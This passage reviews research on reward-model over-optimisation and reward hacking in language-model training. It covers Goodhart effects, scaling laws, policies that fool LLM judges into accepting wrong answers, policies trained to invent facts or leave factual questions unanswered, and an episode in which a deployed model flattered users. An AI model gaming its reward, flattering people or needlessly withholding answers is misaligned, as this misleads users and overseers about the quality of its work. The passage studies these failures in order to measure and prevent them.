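Version 12 showed clear signs of over-optimisation. The reward model for user conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. With real users, engagement breadth barely changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also rose sharply. The team then set a ceiling of 65% on the reward-model win rate, with 60% as the ideal, so that a very high proxy score became a warning. Engagement rose again in the next three versions, but the ceiling is a rule of thumb based on a handful of releases.

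Nie and colleagues also tested four successive reward models, each trained on all the data up to its date, on four batches of comparisons. The first figure in each cell is accuracy on "static" comparisons, in which annotators judged replies in finished conversations. The second is accuracy on "interactive" comparisons, in which annotators chatted with the character themselves.

| Reward model trained up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
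|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

On batches that came after their training data, the reward models were roughly 55–60% accurate on static comparisons and 50–55% on interactive ones, where chance is 50%. Training on a batch raised accuracy on that batch by up to 17 points but had little effect on accuracy for older batches. For example, training on three more batches raised accuracy on September's static comparisons only from 72.5% to 74.2%.

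These figures weaken the case that a judge becomes more skilled with each batch it trains on. Accuracy over all the data rose from 65.2% to 74.6% on static comparisons, but the September model had trained on only one batch in the table, while the December model had trained on all of them. The judge didn't get much better at judging data it hadn't trained on. If skill accumulated, each model should do better than the last on the batch that comes next. The static scores for the next batch were 57.2%, 55.7% and 61.9%. The last score is encouraging, but three scores are too few to establish a trend.

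Users, product features and some of the annotators' questions changed between batches, along with the policy. The labels were also noisy. In a separate test where three annotators judged each pair, training improved a reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to only 60.2% on randomly chosen single labels, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three agreed. But noisy labels lower every figure in the table, and can't easily explain why a model scores 72% on one batch and 57% on the next.

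The product still kept improving. In the bell-curve model above, best-of-four selection gains 0.22 when $s=1$, even with a judge that ranks only 57% of pairs correctly. Small gains can add up if developers renew the data before the judge's errors outweigh them. Fresh prompts also helped. The team trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and one on prompts from earlier versions. The policy trained on the latest prompts did better by 10.6% in depth and 1.6% in breadth.

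### How widely the judge spreads its scores

Accuracy measures whether the judge puts two answers in the right order, but not how far apart it puts them. The distance doesn't matter for best-of-n, so a judge with perfect accuracy is always the best choice there. It does matter for reinforcement learning, which makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the expected score. If a judge scores every likely answer between 0.70 and 0.71, the policy learns very slowly even if the order is perfect.

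Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity reward variance. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ drawn independently from the current policy, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

They proved that the time needed to raise the gold score by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. If $V$ is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

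They then tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters against each of the five reward models in their comparison, and against a perfectly accurate judge whose scores they had squeezed together until the variance was only 0.111. The gold score rose much more slowly with the squeezed judge than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the gold score directly, because the gold score had a variance of only 0.256.

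After one pass, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because one of the six judges was deliberately made perfectly accurate but with little variance in its rewards. Accuracy also matters more the longer training lasts. With an imperfect judge, the gold score levelled off sooner and could eventually fall.

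Multiplying a judge's scores to spread them out has the same effect on the training objective as weakening the KL penalty, and it also magnifies the judge's errors. Razin and colleagues put all the judges on a common scale before comparing them, so their result concerns how well a judge separates this policy's answers relative to how much its scores vary in general.

The best judge depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues tuned several language models against four public reward models, no single reward model produced the largest gold-score gain for all of them. The reward model that was least accurate on a standard benchmark had the highest score variance for every policy. Tuning against it raised its own scores the most, but the gold score did not rise to match. In repeated training, every round starts from a different policy, so a judge that separated the answers well in round one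 may give them nearly equal scores by round five. Meta's team responded by choosing prompts on which the reward model's scores varied most between replies. This avoids prompts from which the policy can learn nothing, although scores can also vary because the judge is making mistakes.

### Testing a judge by training with it

Researchers had noticed before this theory that the most accurate reward model does not always produce the best policy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, tuned small T5 language models to answer questions, using reward models from different stages of their own training. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies for relevance, factuality and completeness. The evidence is weak, however, because the reward models that graded the final policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best ones used in training.

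Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. A reward model's accuracy predicted how well the tuned policy would do, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

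Testing the judge on answers from the starting policy didn't reliably improve the prediction, which rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. Those answers represent the current policy only for the first few steps. Testing the judge on pairs of a very good answer and a middling one did help with PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy harder than best-of-n does, so the judge's accuracy among good answers matters more.

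Later benchmarks are designed to predict training results. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025) predict best-of-n results well, but reinforcement learning results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same base model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two rival benchmarks. Those coefficients are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and with so few models even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

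In *R-Align* (2026), the judges are language models that explain their verdicts. Their accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the policies they trained, while a score that also checks whether the judge's reasoning is sound correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The contrast is probably overstated, because on one of the three test sets all the judges had accuracies between 73% and 76%, and such small differences can't predict much.

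The most direct test is to train a policy with each judge and compare the results. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this with mathematics problems, using an answer key for the gold score. They tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. One judge was a language model trained to give probabilities for its verdicts and calibrated on about a thousand labelled answers. Another judge's verdicts came from the ordinary output probabilities of the same underlying model. Random scores and the answer key served as lower and upper reference points.

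| Source of the scores in training | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random scores | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

On the policy's own answers, the calibrated judge's probabilities were off by half as much as the ordinary judge's, and it ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often. But its lead of 1.3 points in the final result could be chance, because the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1. A better judge had few chances to make a difference, because in 57% of the groups the eight answers were all correct or all wrong.

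The calibrated judge was slightly too cautious on the full set of problems but too generous on harder ones. On a set that the untrained policy mostly failed, it put the average chance that an answer was correct at 28%, when only 17% were. The policy trained with this judge on the hard problems solved 74.1% of the test problems, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key. This difference could be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

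## Over-optimisation of a fixed judge

A frozen judge scores an answer the same in round five as in round one, so extra rounds only push the policy harder towards answers that the judge already scores highly. In the ideal case, the size of this extra push can be calculated with a little algebra.

### More pressure from the same scores

If each round uses the latest policy as its reference, $T$ ideal rounds with KL penalty $\beta$ produce $\pi_T \propto \pi_0\, e^{T r/\beta}$, the same policy as one round with penalty $\beta/T$. If the reference stays fixed at the original policy, rounds after the first change nothing. When the scores $r$ are normally distributed under the original policy, updating the reference makes the KL divergence from that policy grow with the square of $T$, so five rounds produce 25 times the divergence of one.

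Best-of-$n$ selection also compounds over rounds. Let $u$ be the share of the original policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The best of $n$ draws scores no higher than that answer only if none of the draws scores higher, which has probability $u^n$. If the policy learns to imitate the winners perfectly, another round raises this to $(u^n)^n = u^{n^2}$, so $T$ rounds match a single selection from $n^T$ draws. *BOND* shows that best-of-$n$ is the solution of an objective in which the score is $\log u$ and the KL penalty has weight $1/(n-1)$. With $n=8$, one round is equivalent to a weight of 1/7, two rounds to 1/63 and three to 1/511.

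Six rounds of best-of-8 sampling need only 48 samples per prompt, yet they select as strictly as a single round of best-of-262,144, which few developers would pay for.

If the original policy gives an excellent kind of answer once in 10,000 tries, one batch of samples will probably miss it. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* points out that each refreshed round makes such answers more likely to appear in the next batch, provided the original policy could produce them at all. But each round also makes rare bad answers more likely to appear if the judge mistakenly scores them highly.

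Real training stops short of the ideal optimum, so the path it takes can matter too. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalence on a small model that summarised Reddit posts. One run kept the original reference with $\beta = 0.06$. Another used $\beta = 0.3$ and reset the reference to the current policy every 200 steps, so five rounds should have led to the same optimum. At the predicted point, the proxy scores were similar, but the gold score was much higher with resets. When each method used its best penalty, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. They also helped two of the three other models tested.

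Ackermann and colleagues think that long training after each reset moves the policy into flatter regions, where small changes to its weights barely affect the score. In the run they tracked, the reward model predicted the gold model's preferences better as the policy settled into such a region. On a broader set of instructions, resets did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for one model size and worse for two. Resets can make better use of the same judgments on some tasks, but they need many more training steps, and the frozen judge's mistakes remain in every round.

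### Measuring the damage

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the founding study of how far a policy can be optimised against a judge before the gold score falls. The researchers needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which gave the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-$n$ or PPO, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score. They normalised the gold score so that the original policy's scores had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

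The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the KL penalty coefficient. A higher $\alpha$ means a faster early gain, and a higher $\beta$ means an earlier decline. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its prediction held when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

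One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows what the proxy rewarded. With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a sentence about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked an answer about potholes, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

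Larger proxies did better. $\beta$ fell smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, so a larger proxy helped by making the decline later and gentler.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

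A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the smaller policy and gained less from tuning, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With only two sizes compared, this is weak evidence of a general rule.

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same proxy score, so a safe KL limit for best-of-$n$ would stop PPO much too early. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

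The experiment used a gold model in place of human raters, so it can't capture judge errors that arise when raters' choices differ from what they actually want.

### Six rounds of best-of-8

The table combines the best-of-$n$ formula with the rule for repeated rounds, using illustrative constants $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The calculation assumes that the policy imitates the winners perfectly. It also assumes that the proxy score rises in line with $d$, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues observed.

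| Round | Equivalent single selection | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| 2 | best of 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 3 | best of 512 | 5.24 | 2.29 | 1.24 |
| 4 | best of 4,096 | 7.32 | 2.71 | 1.24 |
| 5 | best of 32,768 | 9.40 | 3.07 | 1.19 |
| 6 | best of 262,144 | 11.48 | 3.39 | 1.09 |

The first round brings most of the benefit. Rounds three and four are practically tied on the gold score, and by round six the policy has lost about half of what round two added. This decline can't be detected from the proxy column, because the proxy's increases shrink from the start, while the gold score is still rising.

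The peak's position depends heavily on $\beta$. Here it falls between rounds three and four, but if a better judge halved $\beta$, it would fall between rounds twelve and thirteen. Even round six is slightly beyond the range anyone has tested, and rounds twelve and thirteen are far beyond it. The example also assumes that the same constants apply throughout. A team running six rounds would not know these constants in advance and would need gold scores to estimate them.

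### Why the gold score turns down

The adage that a measure stops working once it becomes a target is usually called Goodhart's law. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish several ways this happens, and Gao and colleagues use that classification to explain their curves.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of random error. When quality and errors both follow bell curves, a fixed share of every increase in the proxy score reflects a real gain in quality, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never turns down. Gao and colleagues proved that much the same holds when the errors are small and bounded, whatever their distribution.

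Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the policy towards answers where the rule the judge learned no longer holds. A judge that learned "longer is better" from short answers will keep applying that rule after extra length has begun to make answers worse, and every further increase in the proxy score then lowers quality. Gao and colleagues think this effect is the main cause of the decline and of the $\beta$ in their formulas. They found that $\beta$ falls as proxies get larger, and interpret this as a sign that the larger models were more robust on unusual answers.

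The classification also includes causal and adversarial Goodhart. Padding is an example of causal Goodhart, since length correlates with quality because informative answers tend to be long, but padding adds length without adding information. In these experiments, causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates its judge. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for that and warned that their formulas might fail for more capable ones.

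Random errors can also cause quality to decline if a few of them are enormous. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation one, and the judge is perfect except that one answer in 1,000, regardless of its quality, gets a bonus of 100 points. Best-of-10 gains 1.5 points of quality and best-of-100 gains 2.3. Best-of-1,000 gains only 1.4, because an answer with the bonus usually wins.

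Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, some policies can reach any proxy score while being no better than the original model, even with a KL penalty. When errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, so extremal Goodhart is the more likely cause of the declines seen so far, though other kinds of judges could have heavier-tailed errors.

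### The experiment with newer models

When training includes a KL penalty, the gold score seems to plateau more often than it falls steeply. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies and proxy judges with 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families. The gold score was the average score from two reward models with about 8 billion parameters each. Over 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the proxy score rose steadily while the gold score levelled off.

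By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. This share grew during training, in one run from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold score never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. Consistent with this, a run with a looser penalty lost 0.067 and runs with tighter penalties lost at most 0.007. But the main runs differed from each other by more than that, so these single runs don't settle whether the penalty is the cause.

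A flat average can hide large changes in behaviour. The Qwen and Llama judges were matched at 79.8% accuracy, yet they produced nearly opposite failures, which a comparison of their accuracy alone would not have predicted. The Qwen judge gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. The Llama judge gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Two groups of policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training, and usually explained how to look the answer up instead.

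Training the judge on more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. With best-of-64, the unmatched share of the proxy gain was 42% for judges trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for those trained on 20,000 and 17% for those trained on 80,000. The second fourfold increase in data reduced the share by less than the first.

### The most that a set of comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out a limit on what any policy can gain from a fixed set of labels. In their model, each possible answer has an independent gold score drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Raters compare $M$ pairs of answers. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$, and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from the original. The average gain in gold score is then at most

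$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof combines two limits, one of which comes from the KL divergence. The original policy chooses answers independently of the gold scores, so its answers have average gold scores. By a standard inequality, a policy that moves away from it can gain at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. Choosing $t$ to minimise this bound gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

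The other limit comes from the labels. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, which gives the logarithm in the bound. Aouad and colleagues constructed a set of comparisons and a judge that come within a constant factor of this limit, so the bound can be lowered by at most that factor.

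Adding labels brings steeply diminishing returns. If $2pM$ rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the ceiling rises about 15%, from $3.7\sigma$ to $4.3\sigma$. The bound also limits how many rounds are worthwhile. With $2pM = 1{,}000$, the KL divergence stops being the tighter constraint at 6.9 nats, which repeated best-of-8 passes in round four. With $2pM = 10{,}000$, the switch comes at 9.2 nats, in round five. In this model, ten times as many labels add about one useful round.

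The bound is a ceiling that assumes the best possible use of the labels, so it doesn't show how close a real policy gets to it. A policy tuned against a flawed judge may use the labels badly, which is why the measured curves can fall while the bound levels off.

To test how the peak gold score depends on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts they drew 8,192 answers, applied best-of-$n$ at many values of $n$, and recorded the highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy, curves based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in those peaks, while curves based on $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained 80.3% and 57.1%. The first two fits are too close to tell apart, though tests on the larger proxies favoured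 $\sqrt{\log M}$. Under both, the peak rises very slowly with more data.

The experiments have three limitations. The team chose $n$ using gold scores, which a developer would not normally have. They increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results don't show whether more labels per prompt would have the same effect. They also selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy.

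For repeated training, the proof's most important assumption is that developers choose which pairs of answers the raters see without any knowledge of the gold scores. Fresh rounds violate this assumption, because the policy that writes the new answers has already learned from earlier labels. The bound therefore limits what a developer can gain by labelling more of the original policy's answers, but it doesn't apply to labels on a better policy's answers, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

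Gao and colleagues had roughly calculated how much retraining the judge would help. They assumed that developers retrain it $k$ times while the policy covers a total distance $d$ in equal steps, and that each new judge has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, the final gold score is then $\beta d \log k$ higher than with one frozen judge, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. Retraining would not fix the errors that lower $\alpha$, such as random noise in the scores.

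### DPO has the same problem

In basic DPO, the stored comparisons act as a fixed judge. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO over-optimises even without a separate reward model to exploit.

They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths and three methods: DPO; IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers; and SLiC, whose loss stops falling once the gap is large enough. GPT-4 compared the results with the dataset's own summaries. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. With weak penalties, most models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest models began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest model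 trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The formula that Gao and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves. But so did a quadratic in $d$, the shape they had found for best-of-$n$, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

This happens partly because comparisons leave the policy a great deal of freedom. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the original policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the new policy also gives them equal probability. The new policy could therefore split all its answers evenly between A and B, or it could almost always answer C and split the rest evenly. Rafailov and colleagues saw this in a small simulated task, where all three methods moved probability towards sequences that appeared in no comparison.

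The usual training statistics were not useful for predicting the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the policy's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs was almost unrelated to its win rate. Correcting for answer length improved results at some distances but did not prevent the decline.

### What a KL penalty can do

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, but the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the original. At any given distance, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

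If a penalty is a way of stopping early, developers still have to know where to stop. The penalty also has to measure distance from the original policy, because if the reference moves every round, enough rounds will take the policy past the peak.

Other restraints can work better than a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues instead penalised the steepness of the training objective, which steers the policy towards flat regions without tying it to the original policy. On general instructions, a model with 3 billion parameters had a win rate of 59.2% with this method and 52.8% with a KL penalty. The advantage was about 1.6 points for two smaller models. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a judge could also be wrong in some flat regions, and their method would then lead the policy there.

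Another remedy is to use gold scores for some of the training answers. Wang and colleagues checked a random share of answers and gave each checked answer its gold score, minus a penalty if the proxy score had been far too high. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer checks came with larger penalties. Without checks, the final policy beat the starting one in 66.6% of comparisons, according to separate language-model judges. Checking 2% of answers raised this to only 67.2%, while checking 20% raised it to 71.4%. Rare, large penalties made the training signal very uneven, with a few answers dominating each update. Two common remedies that need no gold scores did worse than no remedy. The win rate was 60.4% with a penalty on length and 61.4% when training used the lower of two judges' scores.

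### Stopping without a gold score

Most developers can't obtain a gold score for 20% of their training answers. They can instead split their comparisons between two reward models, as Bai and colleagues did, train the policy against one of them, and stop when its scores start rising faster than the other's. With an even split, each reward model is trained on only half the comparisons.

Stopping rules that rely on the training run alone do badly. *EvalStop* (2026) compared several rules for reinforcement learning on shared computing platforms. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the runs that were exploiting their reward model, and also stopped 24.7% of healthy runs. The loss levels off at about the same point in both kinds of run. Stopping every run at a fixed point saved the most computing time but cut short 64.5% of healthy runs. A rule based on an outside evaluation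 stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of its alarms were correct. Those results depend on the evaluation measuring what the reward model misses.

When best-of-$n$ is used on problems with a right answer, a very high score can be a sign that the answer is wrong. Suppose a prompt has as many correct answers as wrong ones, and the scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. Among answers scoring above 1, most are correct. Above 2 the numbers are equal, and above 4 there are about 17 wrong answers for every correct one. As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ therefore tends to shift from selecting correct answers to selecting wrong ones.

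*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) turns this into a rule that needs no answer key. The rule splits the scores into a higher and a lower group and stops sampling early if the lower group is more spread out. It assumes that the higher group contains the correct answers. When that is false, stopping does harm, because a larger $n$ would eventually have helped. Requiring a gap of at least one point between the groups' averages reduced the harmful cases to 0.40% of problems, and the rule could still stop early in 57% of the cases where wrong answers would have taken over. The rule can't help when the judge scores wrong answers much higher on average.

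Even several outside checks can miss the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a reward model trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the offline benchmarks looked good and users in a trial preferred the new version. Expert testers thought it "felt off", but none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and withdrew it three days later, after the model had endorsed almost anything users told it, including one user's claim to be a god.

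## Language models as frozen judges

Unlike a reward model, a prompted judge doesn't need to be trained on comparisons between answers. Developers show a general-purpose language model the question and an answer, ask whether the answer is right or how good it is, and use the reply as the score. Such a judge accepts some bad answers from the start, and training can teach the model being trained to produce them.

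Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early version of the idea, used a language model in place of human raters for harmlessness. The model read two answers and one of 16 written principles, then chose the less harmful answer. Anthropic trained a reward model on those choices, so the judge used to train the policy was still a trained network. Policies that trained against it for too long became overly harsh, or told most users who raised a harmful topic that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewording the principles seemed to help, as did capping the recorded preference for either answer at 60% when the model had reasoned its way to a firm choice.

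### Mistakes that are there from the start

Let $a$ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (its false-positive rate), and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share $a(1-m) + (1-a)f$ of all answers, which exceeds the policy's true accuracy by

$$(1-a)f - am.$$

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this gap on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had to answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, and it solved 21% of the problems. The judge saw no reference answer. It accepted 96% of the correct answers but also 65% of the wrong ones, so it accepted 72% of all answers before training. Two rounds of DPO on such verdicts raised acceptance to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

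The policy judged its own outputs in that experiment, so it could have become a more lenient judge as it trained. But the original model, which Zhou kept frozen as a check, also accepted the new errors as correct. On a smaller sample, the frozen model's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%.

In the classic over-optimisation curve, quality rises before it falls because high proxy scores are at first a fairly good sign of quality. That early gain can be missing here. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a problem it can't solve, and the judge accepts two. All four are wrong, so training can only reinforce whatever made those two look right. Problems the policy sometimes solves push it towards correct answers, but only weakly if most wrong answers also pass.

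The formula also implies that the gap can't exceed $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong, because $f$ can't exceed 1. When Zhou let the policy reason step by step on a related set of problems, the policy started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points.

Adding more judges of the same kind helped surprisingly little. Zhou combined judges from three model families and accepted an answer only if all three did, but the combined judges still accepted an average of 65% of the trained policy's wrong answers. The judges seem to miss the same plausible errors.

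Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing cut the false-positive rate to 1.2%. Only telling the judge to recompute the answer left the rate at 72%, presumably because it was still following the solution in front of it. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. This method requires a judge that can solve the task and a final answer that can be matched. On programming problems, it helped the larger judges but made one with 1.7 billion parameters worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

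In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against a prompted judge also became more accurate at first, but its accuracy dropped sharply late in training while its reward kept rising. Giving the judge the true answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. Wang, Du and colleagues had found that gold-score checks on 2% of answers hardly helped, so the value of a few true labels probably depends on the task and on how training uses them.

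### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested separate frozen judges on GSM8K. The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge received a problem and a solution, without a reference answer, and replied yes or no. The reward was the judge's calibrated probability of "yes". Wang ran 12 pairings of policy and judge, two to four times each, for 150 to 250 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty.

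Acceptance of held-out answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Accuracy did not follow. Averaged over runs, no pairing gained more than 0.04, or four percentage points, at any checkpoint. With weaker judges, accuracy fell. These are the results for the smaller policy, which began at 33%:

| Judge | Right answer scored above a wrong one, at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
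|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 74% | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen 3B | 84% | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen 7B | 89% | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3B | 76% | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 8B | 84% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 1B | 76% | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 7B | 83% | 27% | 89% | 21% |

To compare judges that started with different false-positive rates, Wang divided each judge's increase by the largest increase possible. The 7B Qwen judge's rate rose from 16% to 47%, about 37% of the possible increase. For the 3B judge, the share was 82%. This share had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so better judges tended to be fooled less. The 95% interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14, and should probably be wider because the 12 pairings share policies and judges.

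Within each model family, the larger judge held up better, but size alone is a poor predictor of how well a judge holds up. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at depths of 37%, 67% and 85%.

The wrong answers the judges accepted mostly looked like ordinary schoolwork. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge scored this solution 0.82 out of 1. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang checked by hand and with an AI assistant, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. Accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than rejected ones, so extra length doesn't explain why the judges accepted them.

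Wang also trained both policies on true labels with the same settings. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 on 500 held-out problems, with an interval from 0.013 to 0.096, so its flat accuracy under the judges came from the judges' scores. The smaller policy gained 0.022, which could be chance. Its failure to improve under the judges therefore can't be attributed to them, though its declines probably can.

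A developer who watched only the training answers would have seen accuracy rise early in 11 of the 12 pairings before it fell again. For the larger policy with the 3B Qwen judge, it rose from 51% to 74%. Most of the rise came from the policy giving its most likely answer more often. After 50 steps, randomly sampled answers to held-out problems were 23 points more accurate than before training, but the policy's single most likely answers had improved by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Training with true labels produced the same early effect.

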